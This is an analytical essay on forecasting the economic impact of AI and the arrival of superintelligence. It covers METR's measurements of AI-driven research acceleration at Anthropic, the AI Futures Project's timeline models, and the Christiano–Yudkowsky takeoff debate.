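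Of these outcomes, only revenue has grown at a pace comparable to the horizon's. Business use has also risen, but much more slowly, and firms' stated plans predicted that rise without METR's measurements. The horizon has not tracked total employment, the share of companies reporting higher or lower profits because of AI, or any effect that official productivity statistics can isolate. Employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen, as a reader of METR's chart would expect, but job postings for developers fell fastest in 2022, when the best models could barely complete tasks that take people a few minutes.

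## Whether coding ability leads on to superintelligence

The time horizon measures coding, so anyone who uses it to forecast superintelligence has to explain how automated coding would lead to AI that surpasses people at everything. The usual explanation is that automated coding would speed up AI research. For that to be enough, AI would also have to choose good experiments, AI companies would need the computing power to run them, and the results would have to improve the next AI enough to keep research accelerating. Until the autumn of 2026, most of the evidence on these steps came from surveys and guesses. In November, METR estimated how much faster progress at Anthropic had already become, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates.

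### After the Automated Coder

There is some evidence that AI already has good research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organization that tests research taste, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers. Partly because of this work, Lifland now estimates that the best researchers' taste is worth four times the median researcher's. On that estimate, an AI with median taste would need only two more doublings to match the best researchers.

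AI companies can most easily train models on verifiable tasks. METR's staff judged evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. An AI could be good at predicting which of two experiments will work this week and still be bad at choosing a line of research that takes two years to produce results.

Computing power for experiments is a more familiar constraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

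$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Ten times as much labor with the same computing power makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it about 12.6 times as fast. On this formula, a company short of chips can always go faster by adding more AI labor, for example by having it design experiments more carefully.

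The formula may overestimate progress at the extremes, where nobody has data. If only a large training run can answer some questions, even perfect researchers would have to wait for it. The AI Futures Project added a related delay to its model in August 2026, because a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from most software improvements. With this change, the model gave a lower probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder.

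The last condition is that each improvement in AI must speed up research enough to produce the next one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this gets harder because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to keep progress at the new pace.

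If it rises faster than that, progress accelerates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considers several toy models. In one, by Tom Davidson, AI reaches superintelligence about a year after software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The model assumes that they can, which is disputed, so it provides little evidence on that question. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

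### Coding uplift and revenue as predictors

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on the time horizon alone to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is still uncertain which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and how superexponential the trend is. The group added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue.

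The group prefers uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so its simple model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *U*<sub>0</sub>, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*<sub>AC</sub>, and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the 21 months start in August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

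Kokotajlo had little firm evidence for the 2x. He treated the 1.04x from METR's late-2025 developer trial as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff had reported a much higher average of 4x in April 2026. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all research labor, which would imply a somewhat higher figure for coding.

The doubling time came from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure, was better than Anthropic's earlier trend predicted. He then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

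Changing one of Kokotajlo's figures at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32x, as in the full model | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doublings take 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |

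Forecasters who use uplift instead of time horizons disagree much less about the endpoint. Raising it from an uplift of 20x to 32x adds only 0.7 doublings, while raising it from a horizon of one work year to 125 adds seven. But they know much less about where AI is now. The gap between a current uplift of 1.04x and one of 4x is more than six doublings of the gain above 1x. Switching from horizons to uplift therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the forecast to the beginning, where better measurements could reduce it.

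The group's revenue method fits the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and works out when AI will reach the corresponding score. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and research. It expects revenue growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year, and uses a current rate of five to seven times a year.

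Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates under all three methods, which he found striking because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. This is mildly reassuring, but he chose all the inputs, and the group admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The dates varied much more between forecasters than between Kokotajlo's methods. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 10–90% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

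### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo also used the group's own scenario, AI 2027, as a check. In August the group estimated that progress was at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

Some predictions were much more accurate than others, which a single figure for the pace does not show. Revenue was close to the scenario and later overtook it. Uplift was far behind, at 17% of the predicted level in an earlier round of grading, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began. In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

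Uplift matters most to the superintelligence forecast because it measures whether AI is speeding up AI research. In August, AI 2027 seemed nearly on schedule judging by benchmarks and revenue, but uplift figures made it seem that this speedup, the scenario's central mechanism, had barely started. Three months later, the group concluded from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for about April 2027, five months ahead of schedule.

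### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access for an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

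METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other evidence, METR estimates that the pace has roughly doubled, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

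Including newer, unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise little change in the pace. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

The result also depends on how the scores are analyzed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable alternatives give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4x. METR suggests that the scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models are. If the first explanation is correct, some of the measured acceleration at Anthropic would be due to an error in the baseline.

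METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted information that it says is confidential and could help other developers go faster. The people at METR who saw the evidence did not find it decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

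Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These figures mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the first week of November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather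 than on what it had observed.

### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from both training compute and better software, and AI labor speeds up only the software. If software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, or three times as fast if it accounts for half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

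Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the software figure, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. She compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, which would help far more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

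Anthropic's staff report a similar number, about 12x. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that this number comes from informal Slack polls in which people chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Their agreement with Cotra's calculation is therefore weaker support than it appears.

Tadepalli tests such numbers by asking what researchers would give up to keep AI. In Greenblatt's formula, making labor seven times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.9 (7<sup>0.55</sup>). Cutting computing power for experiments by 91% slows progress by about the same factor. So a company whose AI made researchers seven times as fast should prefer losing 91% of that computing power to losing the AI. By a similar argument, it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the AI.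 Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree to either trade.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answers of 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount imply a speed-up of only about 1.3x. In the same model, that would raise the overall pace of progress by 10–12%. However, the question compared frontier models with GPT-5.2, an older model that could already do a good deal of coding, so the 1.3x leaves out GPT-5.2's help and underestimates AI's total effect. The answers also came from a different company, and people may be as bad at imagining the loss of 40% of their colleagues as they are at estimating their own speed.

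Other objections concern how companies collect self-reports. METR (2026) criticized the sample size of a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, as well as its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt raises similar doubts about the 4x productivity gain reported for Mythos Preview and asks Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it. His request is reasonable because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

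Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, only 8% of the 41 main contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. An engineer working ten times as fast for eight hours would produce 80 hours' worth. Codex contributors also do work that doesn't appear in the public project, and Anthropic's latest internal models may be much better than the tools they had. Still, the figures make a tenfold speed-up hard to believe for OpenAI's engineers in that quarter.

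Anthropic's code output supports a larger figure, because it has grown much more than the strict bottleneck formula would allow if coding took half of researchers' time. But the extra code may be worth less. A reader of an analysis by Kwa said that AI let their team try more product ideas in code, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

Tadepalli also thinks METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experiment compute when they become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 24% even if AI gives no extra help. Tadepalli concludes that AI labor accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

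Greenblatt's formula shows roughly how this could happen. If labor and computing power rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The distinction between labor and computing power matters for a forecast because a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips as easily as it can copy an improvement in software. This is true even if AI also caused the rest of the gain, because the company bought the computing power in response to AI making its researchers more productive.

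### Company estimates and goals

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This measures research automation much more directly than a time horizon does, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, and an AI can lead a project without speeding it up.

A forecaster can get very different dates from these figures depending on the curve used. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026. Todd, whose extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

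In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system OpenAI described in September 2026, which can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, roughly fits the first goal. Meeting that goal on time is some reason to take the second seriously, though the second also requires research taste, which an intern can leave to others. Goals like these also reflect what a company wants investors and recruits to believe.

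### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed progress much. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason the forecasts changed.

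They started by estimating AI's own contribution at 1.7x, which is about what one gets by attributing 80% of the increase in METR's 1.9x to AI. They then tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported labor uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research | late 2027 |
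| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes only that the recent pace continues and that taste keeps improving with it, so its 2027 date doesn't depend on a self-sustaining explosion. The full model gives an earlier date because it adds further acceleration from automation. The runs that match METR's estimate usually have AI with the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later.

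These five methods are less independent than they appear, because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic. If AI's contribution at Anthropic was really 1.2x, most of the dates would move later.

The forecast of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI also assumes that automating AI research would soon produce such an AI. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is evidence about whether AI research can be automated, while people who expect superintelligence much later mostly doubt that it would soon follow. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields, which could take years to collect. METR's findings concern well-specified tasks, so they give someone who already held that view no reason to abandon it.

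The group's model treats the last step as more AI research. In its favor, a Superhuman AI Researcher could look for methods that learn from less data, as people do, and design ways to collect the missing data. But trials of new medicines and negotiations with real people would still have to run at their own speed. The 35–65% range covers less than 14 months from the date of the forecast, which leaves little time for slow data collection.

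Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's return to the top of several benchmarks with Gemini 4. Google's figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If progress now depended mainly on AI assistance, a company with less of it should be falling behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Google has enormous computing resources and can learn from competitors' published work, and Anthropic's unreleased models may still be well ahead.

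### What the August model missed

In August, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had already lowered the speed-ups expected before full automation. METR's estimate suggests that this reduction was too large.

Other forecasters also expected less. Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR is uncertain about its own estimate, which makes it less clear that forecasters expected too little. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a 1.24x speed-up,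 which is within Greenblatt's range.

The missed forecast counts mainly against the part of the model that converts AI's coding ability into faster research. The time horizon is not a direct input to that part. It is used only to help set how capable an Automated Coder must be, and even there, the group was giving more weight to uplift by August.

But over roughly the period when Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI doubled, METR's chart did not show a comparable acceleration either. The Time Horizon 1.1 data had shown the horizon doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024, and METR's November estimate was slower, at 3.6 months (about 110 days). The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and its chart covers several companies, whose combined acceleration was only 1.4x. Still, a forecaster watching the chart for the start of an intelligence explosion would have had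 no warning.

The type of task may explain some of this. Redwood Research estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected them to be about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons appear to be a third to half as long as on METR's suite. If researchers can make much of their work easy to check, AI could speed up research more than METR's chart suggests.

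The required horizon is also uncertain, and how uncertain it is depends on which estimate of uplift is right. If the best 80% horizon is about eight hours, Kokotajlo's April requirement for an Automated Coder, one work year, would take about eight more doublings to reach, or 29 months at 3.6 months each. Lifland's earlier requirement of 125 work years would take nearly 15 doublings, or about four and a half years at the same rate.

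If Cotra's tenfold estimate also holds for coding, the simple uplift model puts an Automated Coder only about one doubling, or five months, away. Both required horizons would then be far too long. If uplift is 1.3x, as OpenAI's survey implies, the same model puts an Automated Coder six doublings, or 30 months, away, which is almost exactly how long it would take to reach Kokotajlo's required horizon.

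## Whether the two forecasts can be made separately

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that after METR's report on Anthropic, many people reconsidered when superintelligence might arrive. The report covered research at one company, so it gave people little reason to change their forecasts of productivity in hospitals or shops. In this case, people could revise one forecast without changing the other.

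The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes the two forecasts separately. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because he thinks current models lack basic abilities to learn.

### Why either could come first

Economic effects depend on thousands of firms, and often on regulators and public trust. In a debate held over chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that people can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. He also imagined a company that built an AI able to drive a car safely, but ended the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

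Superintelligence might require only a few companies with enough chips, and those companies can use a model in their own research without customers' approval. Slides on Tom Davidson's work, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, therefore define two kinds of "takeoff", the period in which AI approaches and passes human level. One is measured by how fast AI's capabilities improve, and the other by how fast its impact on the world grows.

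Economic effects could also come first. Agents could take over much routine office work without having the research taste needed to improve AI, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back AI research for years while firms learned to use existing models.

Suppose we call the economic impact large if AI adds at least two percentage points to yearly US productivity growth by the end of 2030, or before superintelligence arrives if that is sooner. Superintelligence is early if it arrives by the end of 2030. There are then four combinations:

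| Economic impact | Superintelligence | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Early | Uplift at AI companies, revenue and national productivity all accelerate within a few years |
| Small | Early | Uplift keeps rising and the best models stay inside AI companies, while productivity and employment barely change |
| Large | Late | Many occupations change and productivity rises, but AI research speeds up only as fast as companies can add chips |
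| Small | Late | Benchmark horizons keep growing, but success on real tasks lags, revenue growth slows and investors cut spending |

So far the economic data look more like the two combinations with a small economic impact. We can't tell from them whether superintelligence will come early or late. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it will come early, but Google's finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration points to a later arrival.

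### How one measurement could change both forecasts

A forecaster can give each combination a probability and revise all four with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid m) = \frac{P(c)\,P(m \mid c)}{\sum_{k} P(k)\,P(m \mid k)}$$

Here *c* is a combination, *m* is a new measurement, and the sum covers all four combinations. Suppose METR reports in mid-2027 that agents have a 50% horizon of one work month. In case A the tasks are coding problems that a program can check. In case B they are ordinary office projects that people have to judge. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

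| Combination | Before | Chance of result A | After A | Chance of result B | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large impact, early superintelligence | 15% | 80% | 22% | 80% | 27% |
| Small impact, early superintelligence | 15% | 80% | 22% | 40% | 14% |
| Large impact, late superintelligence | 30% | 50% | 27% | 60% | 41% |
| Small impact, late superintelligence | 40% | 40% | 29% | 20% | 18% |
| **Large impact in total** | 45% | | 49% | | 68% |
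| **Early superintelligence in total** | 30% | | 44% | | 41% |

Result A raises the probability of early superintelligence by 14 points and the probability of a large economic impact by only 4. Result B raises the probability of early superintelligence by 11 points and that of a large economic impact by 23. The horizon is one work month in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the kind of task.

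The two forecasts are nearly separate in case A. If result A had a 45% chance in both of the late combinations, the probability of a large impact would rise only from 45% to 46%. But in case B, a forecaster who treated the measurement as evidence only about economic impact would miss an 11-point change in the superintelligence forecast.

### Revenue and computing power

Money is the most direct link between economic impact and superintelligence. Customers pay for some of the computing power that trains the next models, and investors pay for much of the rest because they expect more customers. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue covered a little under half of its adjusted costs. If revenue stays below expectations for long enough, investors may stop covering the rest of the costs.

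Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that investment and computing power could keep growing at recent rates until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2025), Joel Becker of METR similarly said that power and other physical limits may be manageable until 2030, but that even the largest technology companies and governments can't increase their spending forever. He showed how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay gains in the time horizon if the two grow in proportion, an assumption he considers reasonable unless a software-only singularity begins.

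A spending slowdown would delay longer horizons more. Suppose the 50% horizon is one work week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months until January 2028, when a spending slowdown makes each later doubling take twice as long. The horizon would reach one work year about six months late and 125 work years more than two and a half years late. Revenue therefore matters to someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, but someone who expects it in 2027 can nearly ignore revenue, because companies have already raised much of the money they will spend by then.

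More computing power also produces more revenue. In his 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil estimated that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per top-end chip's worth of computing power. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, so better models had brought in more money only because companies were running more chips. On those figures, economic forecasts and forecasts of computing power depend on each other.

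### Usefulness as evidence of ability

Revenue may also indicate how capable AI is. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do what knowledge workers do. Firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and bad hires are expensive. Copying a proven AI worker would be much easier. Patel therefore attributed low AI revenue, then about four orders of magnitude below knowledge workers' wages, to weak models rather than slow adoption.

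The gap has since narrowed. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn about $115 billion a year, and Erdil's estimate for work that people can do from home, $20 trillion a year, is about 170 times as large. By Patel's argument, the narrowing is evidence that AI has become more generally capable, so superintelligence should also seem somewhat more likely.

But revenue is evidence about the models that companies sell today, and it provides little evidence about a model that a company might build next year with the help of its own unreleased AI. So Patel can think that current models fall far short of knowledge workers and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

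### Broad automation or research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, makes the most detailed case against separating the forecasts. It responds to the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had described AI's benefits mainly in terms of research and development (R&D).

The argument begins with R&D's contribution to growth. Output per hour in the US grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 points of this to private R&D and, on another estimate, a similar amount to public R&D, which together make up about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on R&D labor. A company that wants to create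 the most value with AI should therefore automate ordinary work.

Someone could accept this part of the argument, which is about value, and still expect superintelligence first, but Erdil and Barnett also make a claim about order. They looked at 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, running equipment or coordinating people. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will already have automated many jobs that are more routine, and the public will have lived through several waves of disruption.

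Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who handle no toxic materials and do nearly everything on a computer. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, the main reply, gives several reasons why AI research could be automated early. AI researchers are so well paid that replacing them would be worthwhile even if the first AI workers were expensive to run. A failed attempt does less harm in research than in surgery. Regulators rarely require a human to do AI research. AI companies also understand the work and can train AI on years of their own code and records.

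According to the reply, broad automation may contribute more to growth, but automating research matters more strategically, since automating work on AI, chips and weapons could increase a country's power much faster than automating shops. The reply also suggests that AI could improve chip design, which would give AI companies more computing power without the whole economy having to change first. A reader added that coding tools had only recently become good, so the absence of a research boom by early 2025 showed little.

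Another critic asked whether curing all disease would be worth more than any amount of automation. In the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the essay's authors agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people at practically everything, but replied that this does not determine whether the value will come mainly from research.

The dispute about order depends largely on *σ*, here a measure of how well extra research labor can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. If labor and computing power have equal weight and *σ* is below 1, unlimited labor can raise research output by at most a factor of

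$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for *σ* between labor and capital in US manufacturing, which gives a limit of about 5. If *σ* is 0.9, the limit is 512. Greenblatt's formula for software progress implies a *σ* of exactly 1, at which there is no limit. An early, research-driven superintelligence could therefore be nearly impossible or quite plausible depending on *σ* for AI research, which nobody has measured well.

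Events since then have weakened the claim about order more than the claim about value. Agents now do a large share of the coding at AI companies, and METR thinks AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, while employment in most occupations has hardly changed. Nobody has fully automated AI research, though, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right about which comes first.

Erdil now gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he still thinks the slower path is more likely.

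### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that large economic effects would come before superintelligence. His test for this "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% he described as normal.

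He argued mainly that a slightly worse AI should come before an incredibly intelligent one and have nearly as large an effect. If one AI could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one could have made the same improvement in a month and would have reached that level first. By the end, he expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI and probably trillions in revenue, which would leave few overlooked ideas for a small team to exploit.

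Yudkowsky argued that similar technologies need not have similar effects. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain structures that people have, but have made no progress toward reaching the moon. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and reached 10% of its transactions. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average, but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

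Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, while AI companies try hard to make every model useful. This is a good reply about products but a weaker one about AI that speeds up AI research, because the feedback could pass a threshold even if each model were only slightly better than the last. Christiano himself described that feedback as gradual, with AI first making the whole field twice as fast, then perhaps doubling its speed again in six months, and again in three.

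Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet. Yudkowsky agreed that a year of 10% world growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's prediction than his own. But Christiano could win the bet while the world was still normal, whereas Yudkowsky could win only when the world was ending. Christiano thought sudden jumps in AI's value, from nothing to a great deal, would count in Yudkowsky's favor. He also said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Yudkowsky worried that revenue would be an unfair measure, because competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product.

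By those standards the evidence is mixed. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research in steps, much as Christiano described. Revenue has also grown without one sudden jump from zero. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and Yudkowsky's explanation that institutions absorb improvements slowly fits the economic record well.

Flat GDP is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it seems. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for people and that its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI would add about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% to total output in successive years. With ordinary growth included, that passes Christiano's test. Yet in the first of those four years, the economy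 would just seem to be doing well.

Christiano has moved his forecast of superintelligence much earlier. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of it within a year if AI companies do not slow down. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling would have needed to start in late 2023 to finish by the time he now thinks superintelligence could arrive, and at normal rates output grows by only about a tenth in three years. So if superintelligence arrived on that schedule and output then doubled within a year, his 2018 prediction would be wrong. He had allowed for this, giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

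### What companies' pursuit of revenue reveals

AI companies sell advertising, build office tools and train models to use spreadsheets. Some people infer that the companies don't really expect superintelligence soon, since it would make such products pointless. Patel (2025) made a more technical version of this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that the industry building practice environments to teach models skills such as browsing the web and using Excel would be unnecessary if companies were close to an AI that could learn those skills on the job, as people do.

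The inference from revenue is weak, because a company needs money whether or not it expects superintelligence. A company that expects superintelligence in two years still has to pay for chips until then, and it can raise money more easily if it meets this year's revenue targets. A few hundred engineers working on advertising also cost little compared with a data center, and their work protects the company if progress slows. Pursuing revenue is therefore about equally likely under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it barely changes their probabilities.

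Patel's version is harder to dismiss because it concerns how the companies try to make models more capable rather than how they raise money. But practice environments could be the quickest way to build an AI that automates research, even if an AI that learns better would later make them unnecessary.

How a company divides its chips between customers and research would be better evidence of what it expects from AI progress. Ending sales of a profitable model so that its researchers could use the chips would make much more sense if the company expected the faster progress to be worth far more than the lost revenue.

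### Models that forecast both

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that most economists who study AI leave out recursive self-improvement, while most research on explosive growth leaves out the practical constraints on an AI company. The economist Anton Korinek's slides include both ways AI could speed up growth, through machines that reproduce themselves and machines that improve themselves.

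Davidson's takeoff model links economic impact and superintelligence through effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which increases its economic impact and attracts investment in more computing power. Automation also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year.

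Erdil discusses GATE, a related Epoch AI model, in *How Close Are We to AGI?*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. GATE combines a model of AI development based on computing power, a model of which tasks AI automates, and a model of economic growth. In GATE, investors decide how much output to reinvest in chips and research.

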